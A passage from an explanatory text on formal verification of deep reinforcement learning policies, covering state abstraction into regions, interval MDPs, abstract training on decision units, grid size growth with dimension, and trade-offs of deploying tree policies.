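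More complicated properties also enlarge the model. To check that a robot visits one room before another, the model checker must track which rooms the robot has visited. Marzari and colleagues warn that the combined model can be exponentially larger than the original.

### Grouping states into regions

A continuous system has infinitely many states, so a program cannot query the network in each one. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, group the states into boxes. They divide each box into parts within which the network always chooses the same action, then compute a set that contains every possible next state. The environment is deterministic except that the equipment sometimes fails to carry out an action correctly.

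The grouped model no longer records exactly where in a box the system is. The model checker therefore assumes the worst position at every step, which gives an upper bound on the probability of failure. The bound holds for the original network from every starting state in the box, over a limited number of steps.

A network that chooses actions randomly may have different action probabilities at every point in a region. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Bacci and Parker use mixed-integer programming to bound these probabilities. The resulting model is an interval MDP, a kind of robust MDP. If the range of probabilities in a region is too wide, they split the region.

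Wide ranges quickly make the bound too loose to be useful. Suppose a car's network brakes with probability between 0.90 and 0.97 in some region, and any failure to brake causes a crash. If the car stays in that region for seven steps, the bound on the probability of a crash is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. If the network actually brakes with probability 0.97 in every state the car visits, the true probability is 19%.

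The next table shows some of the 2022 results for networks with two layers of 32 or 64 neurons. Merging means that when a new region lies inside an earlier one, the program reuses the earlier one. This saves time but makes the model coarser.

| Task | Steps | Shape of regions | Merging | Regions in the model | Bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 20 | rectangles | yes | 7,796 | 63% | 30 |
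| Bouncing ball | 20 | rectangles | no | 23,337 | 0.6% | 91 |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | octagons | yes | 6,273 | 0% | 33 |
| Cruise control | 7 | rectangles | yes | 3,776 | 62% | 29 |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagons | no | 16,899 | 3.1% | 152 |
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | rectangles | yes | 14,726 | 5.7% | 71 |

The octagons prove that the ball policy cannot fail within 20 steps, so the 63% bound for the same policy comes entirely from the coarse model. The two cruise-control rows also differ in how finely the program split the regions. The lowest bound in the study for that task was 3.1%, but the true probability could be much lower.

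### Training on regions from the start

Much of this work goes into determining how the network's output varies within a region. In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoid this by dividing the continuous state space into a finite number of "decision units" before training. They train the network on the units instead of the exact states, so its action probabilities are constant within each unit. Querying the network once per unit then gives all the action probabilities exactly, whatever the network's size.

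The environment still has to be approximated, because two states in the same unit may lead to different units. Suppose a gauge rises by 0.15 per step and the units are 0.2 wide. The gauge takes seven steps to go from 0 to 1. But some readings in each unit lead to the next unit in one step, so the grouped model allows the gauge to reach 1 in five steps. Yang and colleagues therefore also construct an MDP and compute upper bounds on the probability of becoming unsafe. They report tighter bounds over longer horizons than the leading earlier method, with less computation.

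The guarantee covers the network together with the step that assigns each state to a unit, so the deployed system must include that step. Bak and Tran also rounded the inputs of the ACAS Xu networks, but only after training. Training on the units lets the network adapt to the lost detail, but not recover all of it. If a machine is best replaced at a wear level of 0.5 and one unit spans 0.4 to 0.6, the policy has to treat every reading in that unit the same way. Smaller units reduce this loss, but more of them are needed.

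### How grids grow with dimension

A uniform grid with n levels in each of d variables has nᵈ cells.

| Variables | 10 levels each | 100 levels each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 10¹⁰ |
| 7 | 10⁷ | 10¹⁴ |

At a million queries per second, listing a network's actions in 10¹⁰ cells takes just under three hours, while 10¹⁴ cells take more than three years. Storing the Markov chain is harder still. The chain for the 10 × 10 collision task has about 29 transitions per state, and at the same ratio a chain with 10¹⁰ states would have about 290 billion transitions.

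The collision task also shows how quickly the number of states grows with grid resolution. The agent and two obstacles have two coordinates each, so the chain has 10⁶ states on the 10 × 10 grid and 12⁶, almost three times as many, on the 12 × 12 grid, where the model checker failed. The original ACAS Xu table has 120 million points for seven variables, an average of only about 14 levels per variable.

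The reduction from exploring only reachable states varies widely. The taxi's chain contains 3% of the states in its MDP, but the collision chain on the 10 × 10 grid contains 93%. Trees avoid uniform grids. The Atari Pong tree divides a seven-variable space into 385 boxes, whereas a grid with ten levels per variable would have ten million cells. However, a small tree does not make the environment simpler to analyse.

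### Whether to deploy the explicit version

A proof that covers only a tree is useful only if the tree is deployed. An explicit policy can also be easier to repair, as the Pong example shows. In a finite model, an engineer can also list the network's action in every state and start policy iteration from that list. The resulting table is optimal for the model, so Tan and Hartman's ranges apply to it.

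But if the full model is small enough for this, dynamic programming could have solved it without a network. A network is more useful when the full MDP is too large to solve but the chain is still small enough to check. For the collision task, on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, this range of sizes was narrow. The full MDP was already too large on the 10 × 10 grid, and the chain became too large on the 12 × 12 grid.

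Replacing the network may also reduce performance. The half-cheetah tree earned 4% less reward than its network, and with 9,757 nodes it would be hard for a person to read. A tree that tests one variable at a time can only approximate a rule such as "brake if the distance is less than twice the speed" by dividing the input space into many small boxes, while one neuron can compute the comparison. Trees also need meaningful inputs. The Atari Pong tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, although the network it imitated played from images.

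An engineer can instead keep the network and use the explicit model to look for faults in it. Gross suggests building a small discrete model even for a policy trained in a large or continuous environment. The computed probabilities would apply only to the small model, but a fault such as neglecting maintenance near the end of the plan comes from the policy and may also appear in similar environments.
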